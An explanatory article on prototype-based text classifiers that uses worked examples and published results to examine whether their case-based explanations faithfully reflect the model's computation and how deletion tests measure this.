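# Faithfulness and human evaluation of prototype explanations for text classifiers

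## What is a prototype explanation, and what would make it faithful?

A text classifier sorts text into categories. For example, it might label restaurant reviews as positive or negative, or separate propaganda from other sentences in the news. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which turn a text into long lists of numbers and compute the category from those numbers, using millions of parameters adjusted during training. They are often accurate, but people can't tell why a particular review was classified as negative by reading the parameters.

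Researchers can try to explain a network's output by analysing the trained network from outside, for example by estimating how much each word pushed the result up or down. These estimates, called post-hoc explanations, may fit the network poorly. Researchers can also build a network whose own computation runs through something readable, as prototype networks attempt to do. A prototype network learns a limited set of reference points, called prototypes, and classifies a new text by its closeness to them. The explanation consists of training examples that lie near those points. For example, a review counts as positive because it resembles particular earlier positive reviews. Researchers call this case-based reasoning, and doctors do much the same when they recall past patients with similar symptoms.

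The idea came to text from image classification. Ming and Qu (2019), in *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, presented ProSeNet, the first prototype network for sequences, and tested it on vehicle fault logs, heartbeats, proteins and restaurant reviews. Most of the direct tests of prototype explanations for text date from 2020 to 2024 and use language models such as BERT and BART, which are far smaller than the systems of 2026. The design is still in use. Han, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *MD-ProTector*, detect machine-written text with prototypes and a language model of 125 million parameters, while Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, have put prototypes into text-generating models of up to 1.6 billion parameters. It is still unclear whether findings about a BERT classifier apply to models like these.

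### One sentence through the network

A text prototype network is a text classifier that scores classes using an input's similarity or distance to learned prototype vectors. For example, one might sort reviews into positive and negative, including this invented one, "The soup was wonderful and the waiter was kind".

The encoder, a language model, first turns the review into a vector called its embedding. This vector is a list of numbers, 1,024 of them for the encoder RoBERTa-large, and represents a point in a space with that many dimensions. Training tends to place texts with the same label near each other.

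The prototype vectors are points in the same space. They usually start at random positions, and training adjusts them along with the encoder. Training penalizes wrong answers, as in any classifier. It usually also penalizes prototype vectors that lie far from every training example, and training examples that lie far from every prototype vector. Ming and Qu added a penalty for prototype vectors that lie close together, because without it they kept getting near-duplicates.

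Next comes the comparison. ProSeNet takes the squared distance between the review's embedding e and each prototype vector pᵢ and converts it into a similarity:

aᵢ = exp(−‖e − pᵢ‖²)

The similarity is 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Each prototype has a learned weight for each class. Its contribution to a class is its similarity multiplied by that weight, and the class score is the sum of these contributions. The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

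Suppose the network has four prototypes, each with a weight of zero for the class it does not support. The numbers and sentences in this example are made up.

| Prototype | Displayed sentence | Supports | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Delicious food and such friendly staff." | positive | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| B | "Loved the dinner, loved the service." | positive | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
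| C | "Lovely view from the terrace." | positive | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| D | "The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us." | negative | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

"Positive" scores 2.0 + 1.8 + 0.2 = 4.0 and "negative" scores 1.0. The softmax gives "positive" a probability of 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7), or about 0.95. The user sees this prediction and some or all of the displayed sentences, which are the training sentences shown in place of the prototype vectors.

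Prototype B is the most similar to the review, but A contributes more because its weight is larger. This mismatch can be much larger in real networks. *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models* (Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues, 2021) lists the contributions for a review that praises "the good food and kind service". The largest is 4.20 (similarity 0.52 × weight 8.07), from a prototype whose displayed sentence calls the place a "hidden gem" and mentions neither food nor service. A prototype about food and service has a similarity of 0.90 but contributes only 1.10. An interface that ranks prototypes by similarity would therefore show a different sentence first than one that ranks them by contribution.

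Some networks score each class by its single closest prototype instead of adding up scores from several. Hase and Bansal (2020) use this rule in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, as do Han and colleagues (2026), with eight prototypes for human writing and eight for machine writing. Under this rule, the result in the example would depend only on B (0.9) and D (0.5), and A would have no effect.

### The models behind the evidence

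ProSeNet encodes text with a recurrent network, which reads it word by word. The weights linking prototypes to classes are never negative, so a prototype can only add to a class's score. In one of Ming and Qu's examples, a review describes good pizza and extremely slow service. The network labels it negative based on contributions of 0.69 × 2.1 from the prototype "good food but worst service" and 0.30 × 1.1 from "service is really slow".

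Hong, Baek and Wang (2020), in *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory*, doubted that this works for long texts. A ten-sentence review that complains about the wait, praises the food and then attacks the waiter does not clearly resemble any one example. Their ProtoryNet matches each sentence of a document to its nearest prototype, and a recurrent network processes the sequence of prototypes. The explanation is easy to follow, with 7 to 23 prototypes left after pruning, depending on the dataset. But there is no weighted sum, so a reader cannot calculate a prototype's contribution by multiplying two numbers.

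Friedrich and colleagues built Proto-Trex by putting ten prototypes on top of pretrained language models, including BERT and GPT-2. Users can delete or rewrite prototypes they dislike. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022, *PROTOTEX*) built ProtoTEx on BART to detect propaganda. It has twenty prototypes, one of them for sentences without propaganda. It uses distances instead of similarities in the weighted sum, so a large number means a poor match. Das and colleagues set the constant term of the final layer to zero so that everything would pass through the prototypes, and they describe the explanations as faithful by design. The latest of the five is proto-lm (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023, *Proto-lm*). It weights the words of the input before the comparison and gives every class the same number of prototypes, often hundreds.

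The text-generating models of Ley and colleagues depart from this pattern. At each position, the model's internal vector splits into a combination of a few prototype vectors and a residual, the part that the prototypes fail to capture. The model uses both to compute the scores for the next word. Where the residual dominates, even a complete list of prototype contributions leaves out most of the computation.

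### From a vector to a readable sentence

The network computes with prototype vectors, which people can't read. An earlier image network had a decoder, a second network that turned prototype vectors back into pictures. Ming and Qu rejected this for sequences because the decoder's output might not be meaningful. Friedrich and colleagues add that text is discrete, so infinitely many points between those for real sentences don't correspond to any sentence.

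Researchers usually display a prototype vector as text by projection, which assigns the vector to its nearest training example and shows that sentence. In ProSeNet, projection also changes the network itself. Every four rounds of training, the embedding of the nearest example replaces the prototype vector, so the vector then represents an actual sentence. Ming and Qu also allow the projection to drop words, which shortened the average prototype on restaurant reviews from 20.1 words to 15.1.

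Replacing the learned vector with that of the nearest real sentence may make classification worse. Friedrich and colleagues replace the vector in their sentence-level networks and then retrain the final layer to compensate. For prototypes made of a few words, they found replacement unsuitable, so they kept the learned vector and used the nearest neighbour only as an approximation for display. Xie and colleagues also look up the nearest training text of the same class and leave the vector unchanged.

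When the vector stays where it is, the network compares the review with the vector, while the user compares it with the displayed sentence. Suppose prototype A's displayed sentence is at a distance of 0.5 from its vector. The network uses the review's similarity to the vector, 0.8, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.47 by ProSeNet's formula. The review and the displayed sentence are farthest apart when they lie on directly opposite sides of the vector. The distance between them is then 0.97 and their similarity is only 0.39, so a reader who compares the two sentences would be right to find the match unconvincing.

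Recent systems add a further step between the prototype vector and the reader by having a language model describe the prototype. *ProtoSiTex* (Nareti, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) collects the fragments of training sentences nearest to each prototype and has Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise what they share. Ley and colleagues do not replace prototypes with training examples at all, arguing that a point in a text-generating model stands for many possible next words, which no single training example can match. Instead, they have another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, name each prototype from nearby training contexts and the words the prototype favours. Such summaries may describe a prototype better than a single training sentence would, but they can also be wrong in ways that a verbatim training sentence cannot.

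### Faithful, plausible, simulatable

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, and most later work on text relies on this distinction. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its decision. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people, whether or not it is faithful. The two are easy to confuse because a convincing explanation feels true. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

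A prototype explanation can be plausible but mislead the user about why the network chose a label. Ming and Qu noticed that one pattern among their positive prototypes was a string of short compliments ending in exclamation marks. Suppose, though they did not report this, that an encoder places texts near those prototypes because of the exclamation marks alone. The network labels the review "Superb pasta! Lovely staff!" positive, and the user sees a training sentence full of praise for food and staff as the explanation. The user concludes that the praise led to the label, but the exclamation marks did, and the network would also label "Cold pasta! Rude staff!" positive.

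Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot detect this. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement in tests of faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model reached its decision would not need an explanation. They are almost as wary of tests that measure whether users do a task better. They imagine a system that highlights parts of the input as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system works.

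They also advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out part of the model's computation, so a determined critic will always find some input on which the explanation and the model disagree. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model and kind of input.

Simulatability is how well people can predict a model's output. Hase and Bansal, following earlier work by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, distinguish two tests of it. In forward simulation, a person predicts the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an edited version of the input, such as the soup review with "kind" changed to "rude". The counterfactual test would expose the exclamation-mark network, because a user who believed the explanation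 would wrongly expect it to classify "Cold pasta! Rude staff!" as negative. A forward test on ordinary reviews might well not reveal the problem. ProSeNet labelled 95.5 per cent of restaurant reviews correctly, and a person can predict the output of a network that accurate by judging the sentiment and ignoring the prototypes.

### Three questions to keep apart

Whether the prototype vector mattered to the prediction depends on the network alone, not on human opinion. In the four-prototype example, A supplied 2.0 of the 4.0 points for "positive", so it mattered in the last step. That arithmetic does not explain why the encoder placed the review so close to A, which is the step where the exclamation marks would have their effect. Nareti and colleagues call their model only "semi-interpretable" because its embeddings and internal weighting of the text remain opaque, however clear the prototypes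 are.

To be faithful, a prototype explanation must display a sentence that represents the prototype vector. A vector can weigh heavily in the decision even when the displayed sentence is some distance from it, as in the case of 0.8 and 0.39. Replacing the vector with the sentence's embedding removes that distance, but readers still can't tell from a single example whether the sentence's topic, tone, length or punctuation style determined its position.

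Only experiments with people can show whether readers draw the right conclusion from a prototype explanation, and the results depend on what "right" means. A reader may come to a correct view of the text, such as whether it is propaganda, or a correct view of the classifier, such as what label it will assign. When the classifier is wrong, a reader who follows its prototypes closely will predict its label but misjudge the text. Das and colleagues tested both kinds of conclusion, asking some participants whether a sentence contained propaganda and others how the classifier would label it.

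## Is a prototype classifier faithful by design?

Das and colleagues call ProtoTEx's explanations faithful by design because a linear layer connects the prototypes directly to the prediction. Xie and colleagues make a similar argument for proto-lm. They can observe "the exact contribution of each prototype" to the output, so they conclude that the explanations are faithful.

The argument for faithfulness by design is that the class score is just a weighted sum of one number per prototype, so anyone with those numbers and the weights can recompute it. A list of prototypes with their contributions is the last step of the computation itself, whereas a post-hoc explanation estimates what a network did.

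This is correct, but by the same argument almost any classifier would be faithful. The ordinary BERT classifier that Das and colleagues use as a baseline also ends in a linear layer, which multiplies each coordinate of the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. One could list the exact contribution of coordinate 212 to the label "propaganda", but that wouldn't explain anything to a reader, who has no idea what coordinate 212 means. If a prototype network explains its predictions better, it is because readers can understand the things it adds up.

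The text-generating models of Ley and colleagues are a useful check on the argument. Their scores split exactly into prototype contributions plus a residual. The residual is defined as whatever remains after subtracting the prototype contributions, so the split would be just as exact if the prototypes were random vectors. An exact split is therefore no evidence that the prototypes explain anything. A small residual is better evidence, and Ley and colleagues train their models to keep it small.

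### What happens before the comparison

Xie and colleagues concede in their limitations section that proto-lm can only be as interpretable as its underlying language model. This is a major limitation because the language model does nearly all of the computation. Hong and colleagues report a similar imbalance in the 200-prototype version of ProtoryNet, which has more than 256 million parameters in its sentence encoder and only 68,000 in everything that follows.

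Hong and colleagues trained ProtoryNet both with a frozen encoder and with one trained alongside the prototypes. The version with the trained encoder reached high accuracy with few prototypes, which they suggest is because training can move sentences towards the prototypes they match. A review's high similarity to a positive prototype may then mean only that the encoder had already grouped it with the positive reviews before the comparison.

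The number of prototypes also matters. In ProtoTEx, the final layer receives only twenty numbers about each text, one per prototype. With a thousand prototypes, this is hardly a restriction. Just as the distances to three landmarks that are not in a line fix a location on a flat map, the distances to 1,025 suitably spread points fix a location in 1,024 dimensions, the size of RoBERTa-large's embeddings. Xie and colleagues tried up to 1,400 prototypes with this encoder and found that accuracy stopped rising at around 1,000, which they attribute to its 1,024 dimensions. With that many prototypes, the prototype layer can pass on practically anything the encoder has picked up, including the number of exclamation marks.

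Nareti and colleagues call their model only semi-interpretable but describe its explanations as faithful. These descriptions are consistent only if "faithful" refers to the computation from the similarities onwards.

### The vector and the sentence on the screen

The sentence-level version of Proto-Trex computes with the sentences it displays. ProSeNet and ProtoryNet also periodically move their prototype vectors onto training examples during training. ProtoTEx, proto-lm and the word-level version of Proto-Trex keep their learned vectors and display a neighbour from the training data.

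Replacing each learned vector with the vector of its nearest sentence can lower accuracy considerably. Friedrich and colleagues measured this loss, averaging accuracy over the classes so that common labels would not dominate. With the sentence encoder SBERT, accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points on restaurant reviews, 3.2 on film reviews and 9.9 on toxic comments. With the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, it fell by 6.3, 10.1 and 13.0 points. Accuracy fell even though they had retrained the final layer to compensate. These losses show that a learned vector and its nearest sentence are not interchangeable, so when a network keeps its learned vectors, the displayed sentence may lack whatever made the vector useful.

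A further difficulty with the word-level version is that a language model's embedding of a word depends on the words around it, so the vector for "great food" differs from one review to the next. Friedrich and colleagues note that these embeddings probably contain information from the whole text, and that there is no easy way to visualise it. A user who sees four highlighted words therefore can't tell what else their vectors encode.

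In ProtoTEx, different vectors can end up with the same displayed sentences. Das and colleagues retrieved the five nearest training sentences for each of the twenty prototypes. The 100 retrieved sentences included only 17 different ones when distances were not normalised, and 88 when they were. Without normalisation, a reader would have seen much the same sentences for all twenty vectors, although the network had separate weights for each. Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern in proto-lm. When training pulled more prototypes towards each example, more of them shared a displayed text, while accuracy rose slightly.

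Proto-lm also searches for a prototype's nearest neighbour only among training texts of the prototype's own class. If a positive prototype lies closer to some negative review than to any positive one, the user will still see a positive review. The rule therefore hides the kind of prototype that someone checking the network would want to find.

Xie and colleagues measured how far proto-lm's vectors lie from their displayed texts. On two datasets, the average distance was about the same as for ProtoTEx's training method and much smaller than for a training method borrowed from image networks. Ley and colleagues, who don't display a single sentence for each prototype, report that their prototypes typically have an average similarity of 0.94 to 1.00 to the nearest real contexts. Both results are encouraging, but neither shows how many predictions would change if the real example replaced the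 vector.

### Similar or influential?

As the "hidden gem" in the previous section showed, the most similar prototype need not contribute most. These are the four largest contributions that Friedrich and colleagues list for that review:

| Displayed sentence, in brief | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden gem, great friends, great times | 0.52 | 8.07 | 4.20 |
| Delicious food, great service | 0.84 | 3.04 | 2.55 |
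| Welcoming place, great food, phenomenal service | 0.90 | 1.21 | 1.10 |
| High quality, amazing service | 0.79 | 1.16 | 0.92 |

The least similar of the four prototypes contributes more than the next two combined. The other three look like more sensible matches, so ranking by contribution makes this explanation more faithful but less plausible.

The weights are not very stable. Friedrich and colleagues later shortened the prototype sentences and retrained the final layer. The second prototype in the table kept its similarity of 0.84 to the review, but its weight rose from 3.04 to 5.02. The hidden gem prototype dropped out of the top four, and accuracy stayed the same. Each list correctly describes its own network, but a weight of 8.07 is evidently not a fact about restaurant reviews, since a network can be just as accurate without it.

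In their experiments with people, Xie and colleagues displayed the five most similar prototypes rather than ranking them by contribution. In proto-lm, each prototype starts training with a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the others. Ranking a class's prototypes by similarity or by contribution therefore gives the same order initially, but the two orders can differ as training changes the weights.

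Even a large contribution may not matter to the decision. If a prototype has a weight of 2.0 for "positive" and 1.9 for "negative", it can add a lot to the positive score, but it adds nearly as much to the negative one, so it hardly affects which label the classifier predicts. To measure how much each prototype affected the choice between two labels, one has to multiply its similarity by the difference between its two weights.

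### Distances in ProtoTEx

"Influential" is harder to interpret in ProtoTEx because the final layer receives distances instead of similarities. Das and colleagues write that prototypes closer to the input become more "activated", but the closest prototype produces the smallest input to the final layer. Closeness raises a class's score only if the prototype's weight for that class is negative.

The distances also go through instance normalisation first. In its usual form, this subtracts the mean of an input's distances from each one and divides the result by their standard deviation. A prototype at exactly the average distance then contributes nothing, whatever its weight, while an unusually distant one can contribute a great deal.

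This invented example has four prototypes, and prototype D represents sentences without propaganda. The mean distance is 10 and the standard deviation is 5.

| Prototype | Distance | Normalised | Weight for "propaganda" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −1.4 | −1.0 | 1.4 |
| B | 9 | −0.2 | −2.0 | 0.4 |
| C | 11 | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| D | 17 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

D, the farthest prototype, contributes the most. The network labels the sentence propaganda mainly because it is so unlike ordinary sentences. But Das and colleagues rank prototypes by proximity and treat the closest as the most influential, so a user would see the sentence for A first and the one for D last.

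Normalisation also makes each prototype's contribution depend on all the distances, although the score is still a weighted sum. If the other three prototypes were closer to the sentence, B's distance of 9 could be above average, and its contribution would change from positive to negative.

In an appendix, Das and colleagues give a mathematical intuition for why such a layer is interpretable. They describe the prototypes as soft clusters, where a prototype twice as far from the input counts half as much. That calculation leaves out the final layer and its learned weights, so it describes a simpler classifier than the one they trained. Xie and colleagues give much the same justification for proto-lm.

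### The prototypes that stay hidden

Das and colleagues displayed one sentence for each of the top five prototypes. ProtoTEx has only one prototype for sentences without propaganda, so at least four of the five displayed sentences must represent propaganda prototypes. When the network labels a sentence as free of propaganda, the user therefore sees mostly evidence for the opposite label.

The same incomplete list of prototypes can also fit two different decisions. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with an invented image classifier that has five prototypes and a linear final layer. In one picture, the prototype for a royal penguin's beak has the highest similarity score, 8, and "royal penguin" wins by 115 to 47. In another picture, the royal beak still has the highest score, 8, but the scores of two emperor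 penguin prototypes rise from 1 and 3 to 6 and 7, and "emperor penguin" wins by 137 to 115. A user who sees only the top prototype gets the same explanation, the royal beak, for both pictures.

They remedy this by adding prototypes to the explanation until the hidden ones cannot change the label. If the explanation lists the most similar prototypes first, no hidden prototype can be more similar than the last one displayed. In the soup review from the previous section, displaying only B guarantees "positive" a score of at least 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8. The hidden prototype D could still have a similarity of up to 0.9 and give "negative" 1.8 as well, so the label is not yet certain. Displaying A too raises the minimum for "positive" to 3.8 and lowers the maximum for "negative" to 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6, so two prototypes are enough.

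*Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody knows in advance how many prototypes a given input will need, so any fixed number, such as five, is arbitrary. The number needed could be large for proto-lm. Suppose it has 500 prototypes per class, all with equal weights, and the user sees five positive ones with similarities of about 0.9. By the simple rule, 500 negative prototypes could each have a similarity just below that.

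Geometry rules out many of these cases, because a review that lies very close to one prototype can't also be close to another that is far from the first. The 2025 paper uses this to tighten the limits for ordinary distances, and the 2026 paper does the same for cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors. Friedrich and colleagues also use cosine similarity. Both papers tested the method on image classifiers. Adding the most similar prototypes one by one would work in a text network with the same kind of final layer, but it would guarantee only the step from similarities to label and wouldn't explain where the similarities came from.

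Even a complete list would not be enough for ProtoryNet, because an LSTM (a recurrent network) and further layers process the similarities. Hong and colleagues tried replacing the LSTM with models that people can read. On IMDB film reviews, accuracy fell from 91.4 per cent to 85.9 with logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum, and to 83.6 with a decision tree. On Rotten Tomatoes reviews, it fell from 88.1 to 67.1 with logistic regression and to 79.6 with a decision tree. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the simpler models received only one sentiment score per sentence and at most ten sentences. Still, Hong and colleagues conclude that the order of the sentences matters. The list of matched prototypes does not show how the LSTM uses that order.

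The sentiment scores that ProtoryNet displays beside its prototypes have a similar problem. Hong and colleagues obtain them by feeding each prototype sentence into the trained network on its own. In one negative review, the sentence "I used to LOVE this place" matches the prototype "I love this place", which scores 0.972 out of 1. A human reader knows that "used to" introduces a complaint. The LSTM may have treated the sentence as a complaint too, but the displayed score doesn't show whether it did, because the network does not use that score to classify the review.

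### Prototypes that explain another model

In all of these networks, the prototypes are part of the model that makes the decision. Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2025), in *Learning to Explain*, instead use prototypes to explain large language models that have none. They ask a language model to label about 2,000 texts, then train a surrogate, a separate prototype network called ProtoSurE, to produce the same labels. ProtoSurE splits a text into sentences, compares each with 10 to 100 prototypes and adds up the resulting scores. During training it also receives estimates of which words mattered to the language model, but these raise its agreement with that model by less than one percentage point.

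Like proto-lm's, the surrogate's weighted sum exactly accounts for its own output, but not for the language model's. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations are "only as faithful as the surrogate model's approximation" of the language model. Across four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and four datasets, the surrogate gave the same label as the language model 89.58 per cent of the time on average. Agreement ranged from 70.2 per cent, for Llama-3.2-3B sorting encyclopedia entries into four categories, to 98.7 per cent, for Mistral-7B on hotel reviews. Where the two disagree, the surrogate's prototypes support a label that the language model did not give.

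Agreement on labels is also weak evidence of agreement on reasons. Two classifiers that each get 97 per cent of hotel reviews right must agree on at least 94 per cent of them, even if one relies on adjectives and the other on complaints about staff. Wei and colleagues found that 128 training examples were enough for 95 per cent agreement with Llama-3.1-8B on hotel reviews, perhaps because the task is easy. In their tests that remove sentences from the text, the surrogate ranked ahead of four post-hoc methods. A surrogate needs such tests more than a built-in prototype layer does, because nothing in its design connects its prototypes to the language model's computation.

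### What the design guarantees

If the final layer is linear and has no constant term, all the prototypes' contributions add up to the class score. This holds for Proto-Trex and proto-lm, and for ProtoTEx if one counts normalised distances. This is an advantage because an auditor can check the last step with a calculator. But the guarantee covers the prototype vectors and numbers, not the few sentences that users see.

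One could easily test whether those sentences can stand in for the vectors by replacing each vector with the embedding of its displayed sentence, leaving the weights alone and counting how many predictions change. Friedrich and colleagues ran a similar test, but they retrained the final layer after the replacement, which may have hidden part of the effect. To learn why the encoder placed a text near a prototype, researchers have to edit the text and see whether its embedding moves. To learn whether a decision depended on the top-ranked prototypes, they can remove those prototypes and run the classifier again.

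## Does the prediction change when the prototypes are removed?

Removing a prototype that a classifier relies on should change its prediction. To test this, researchers set the prototype's weights to zero for every class and run the same text through the network again. The encoder, the other prototypes and their weights stay the same, so any change comes from removing the prototype.

In the soup review from the first section, prototypes A, B and C contributed 2.0, 1.8 and 0.2 to "positive", and D contributed 1.0 to "negative". Removing them has these effects:

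| Removed | Score for "positive" | Probability of "positive" | Relative drop in score | Relative drop in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 0.95 | | |
| A | 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| B | 2.2 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| C | 3.8 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| D | 4.0 | 0.98 | 0 | −0.03 |
| A and B | 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

Removing any one prototype doesn't change the label. Removing both A and B does, because "negative" then scores 1.0 and "positive" scores 0.2. Removing D slightly increases the network's confidence in "positive", since D was evidence for "negative", but the score for "positive" stays at 4.0.

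### The choice of scale

Removing A halves the score for "positive" but lowers its probability by less than a quarter. The two measures can differ far more than this. Suppose "positive" led by 14 to 1 and one prototype supplied 7 of the 14 points. Removing that prototype would also halve the score, but the probability would stay above 0.99, because the softmax gives nearly the same probability for a large lead as for a very large one.

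The relative drop in score has a different weakness, which is that it can change when the probabilities don't. Adding 10 points to both classes' scores leaves every probability unchanged, since the softmax depends only on the difference between scores. But removing A would then lower the score from 14 to 12, a relative drop of 0.14 instead of 0.50.

Researchers use different scales to measure the change in prediction. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) defines comprehensiveness and sufficiency using the predicted probability. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts changed labels instead, so removing A would score 0 and removing both A and B would score 1.

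The measured change also depends on which class is tracked. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines comprehensiveness using the probability of the originally predicted class, even if the label changes. Removing A and B lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.31. A researcher who compared only the network's confidence in its current label would see a fall from 0.95 to 0.69 and miss that the label had reversed.

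### A large drop in Proto-Trex

Friedrich and colleagues ran the simplest version of the test on MovieReview, a set of positive and negative film reviews. For each test review, they removed the top-ranked prototype and checked whether the network still gave the right label. Each network had ten prototypes, five for each class. The edited versions are networks whose prototypes users had revised.

| Network | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
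|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 80.05 | 69.66 |
| SBERT, edited | 80.24 | 70.76 |
| GPT-2 | 84.57 | 49.91 |
| GPT-2, edited | 84.80 | 55.74 |

The figures are averages over five runs. The accuracy measure gives both classes equal weight, so guessing would score 50. The GPT-2 network did no better than guessing without its top prototype. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the prototypes contribute faithfully to the classification.

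The accuracy figures probably understate how many labels changed. When a network wrongly classifies a review as positive, its top prototype usually supports "positive", and removing it may correct the mistake. These corrections offset some of the new errors. For GPT-2, the label must have changed for at least 35 per cent of reviews, counting both classes equally.

However, a drop this large doesn't show that the top prototype was special, because when the totals for the two classes are close, removing any prototype of the predicted class can change the prediction. Suppose each of the five positive prototypes contributes about 2.0 to its class and each of the five negative ones about 1.8. "Positive" wins by 10 to 9. Removing any one of the positive prototypes, not just the top one, would make "negative" win by 9 to 8.

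The bigger drop also occurred in the word-level GPT-2 network, whose prototypes are more loosely linked to the displayed text because, unlike the SBERT network, it keeps its learned vectors.

### Two measures that are really one in proto-lm

Xie and colleagues removed many prototypes at a time from proto-lm. For each text, they ranked the prototypes by similarity and selected the top or bottom k per cent, with k set to 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50. They then calculated two measures. If z is the score of the predicted class with all prototypes in place:

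comprehensiveness = (z − score without the selected prototypes) / z

sufficiency = (z − score with only the selected prototypes) / z

Comprehensiveness is high when removing the selected prototypes greatly lowers the probability of the predicted class, and sufficiency is low when keeping only those prototypes lowers it little.

Xie and colleagues averaged the results over four datasets. SST-2 and SST-5 contain film reviews, which the network sorts into two and five grades of sentiment. For QNLI, the network decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and for MNLI, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Comprehensiveness generally rose as they removed more of the most similar prototypes, and sufficiency generally fell as they kept more of them. Removing the least similar prototypes changed the score relatively little, while keeping only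 those changed it a lot. They take these trends as evidence that the prototypes influence the network's decisions and are faithful.

The four trends provide at most two pieces of evidence. In proto-lm, the class score is a sum of contributions, so the score with only the selected prototypes and the score without them add up to z. It follows from the formulas that comprehensiveness and sufficiency always add up to 1, so either can be calculated from the other. In the soup review, for example, selecting A and B gives a comprehensiveness of 0.95 and a sufficiency of 0.05.

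At k = 50, even the results for the top and bottom prototypes give the same information, because removing the top half is the same as keeping the bottom half. On the probability scale, the two measures would give different information. Removing A and B lowers the probability of "positive" by 67 per cent, while keeping only A and B raises it slightly, from 0.95 to 0.98, because D is also removed.

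The remaining trends are not surprising either. The least similar prototypes tend to contribute little. Training pulls texts towards prototypes of their own class and pushes them away from the rest. On SST-2 and QNLI, half the prototypes belong to each class, so the most similar half probably consists mostly of prototypes for the predicted label. Removing them takes away nearly all the evidence for that label.

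The groups are also larger than the explanations that people see. In a network with 1,000 prototypes, the top 1 per cent is ten prototypes, but Xie and colleagues showed people only five. The tests therefore provide little evidence of whether the five displayed prototypes had much effect on the prediction. If 500 prototypes for a class contributed equally, removing five would reduce their total contribution by only 1 per cent.

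Dividing by the score can also reverse the sign of the result. If the score of the predicted class falls from −1 to −3, the network is less confident, but the comprehensiveness formula gives −2. Negative scores are quite possible on SST-5, which has five classes. With proto-lm's starting weights, a text equally similar to all prototypes would get a negative score for every class.

### How redundancy hides influence

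Removing a prototype may barely change the prediction, even when the network relies heavily on what that prototype represents, because other prototypes represent the same thing. Suppose training had produced ten near-copies in place of A, each with a similarity of 0.8 and a weight of 0.25. Together they would contribute 2.0, as A did. Removing one would lower the probability of "positive" only from 0.95 to 0.94, so each copy would look unimportant even though the group contributed more than any other prototype.

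Redundancy hides the effect of removing a prototype even more when a network scores each class by its closest prototype, as Han and colleagues' detector of machine-written text does. If someone removes B for the soup review under this rule, A becomes the closest prototype, the similarity falls from 0.9 to 0.8, and the label stays the same.

Hong and colleagues found many redundant prototypes in ProtoryNet, which matches each sentence of a document to its nearest prototype. They trained it on Amazon reviews with 200 prototypes and counted how often each one was the nearest match in a separate set of reviews. One prototype matched more than 40 per cent of sentences, while 92 matched none. They discarded every prototype that matched fewer than 0.5 per cent of sentences, which left 14. After they retrained the layers that follow the prototypes, accuracy was 0.918, the same as with all 200.

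Hong and colleagues suggest that their training penalty for similar prototypes is responsible. Once a few prototypes cover the data, the penalty pushes the surplus ones away from the others and so away from all sentences. Accuracy also held steady through heavy pruning when they started with 100 or 400 prototypes, and fell only when very few were left.

Pruning followed by retraining doesn't test the same thing as setting weights to zero, because retraining lets the rest of the network adapt. The result shows that 14 prototypes are enough for the task, but not that the original network ignored the other 186. It may have used some of the rarely matched ones for particular reviews, then adjusted to their removal during retraining. The 92 prototypes that never matched a sentence are the only ones whose removal without retraining would clearly have left the predictions unchanged on the reviews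 checked for matches.

Other classifiers also need few prototypes. Han and colleagues trained their detector with different numbers of prototypes per class and measured average recall, the mean share of human-written and machine-written texts that it identified correctly. Average recall was 94.50 per cent with one prototype per class, 95.03 with two and 95.14 with eight, and declined with more than eight. *A Transformer and Prototype-based Interpretable Model for Contextual Sarcasm Detection* (2025) describes a sarcasm detector with 20 prototypes per class and reports that very large numbers of prototypes increased redundancy but performance stayed similar.

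A prototype can be replaceable even if its contribution is large. Friedrich and colleagues replaced an influential negative prototype in their restaurant-review network, a complaint about customer service and safety, with "They offer a bad service." After they retrained the final layer, accuracy was 93.79 per cent, compared with 93.64 before the replacement.

Sometimes no other prototype can replace one that is removed. Das and colleagues also trained a simpler version of ProtoTEx without the prototype for sentences free of propaganda. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.62 averaged over the two classes, compared with 0.75 for the full network. The two versions were also trained differently, so the missing prototype may not explain the whole gap.

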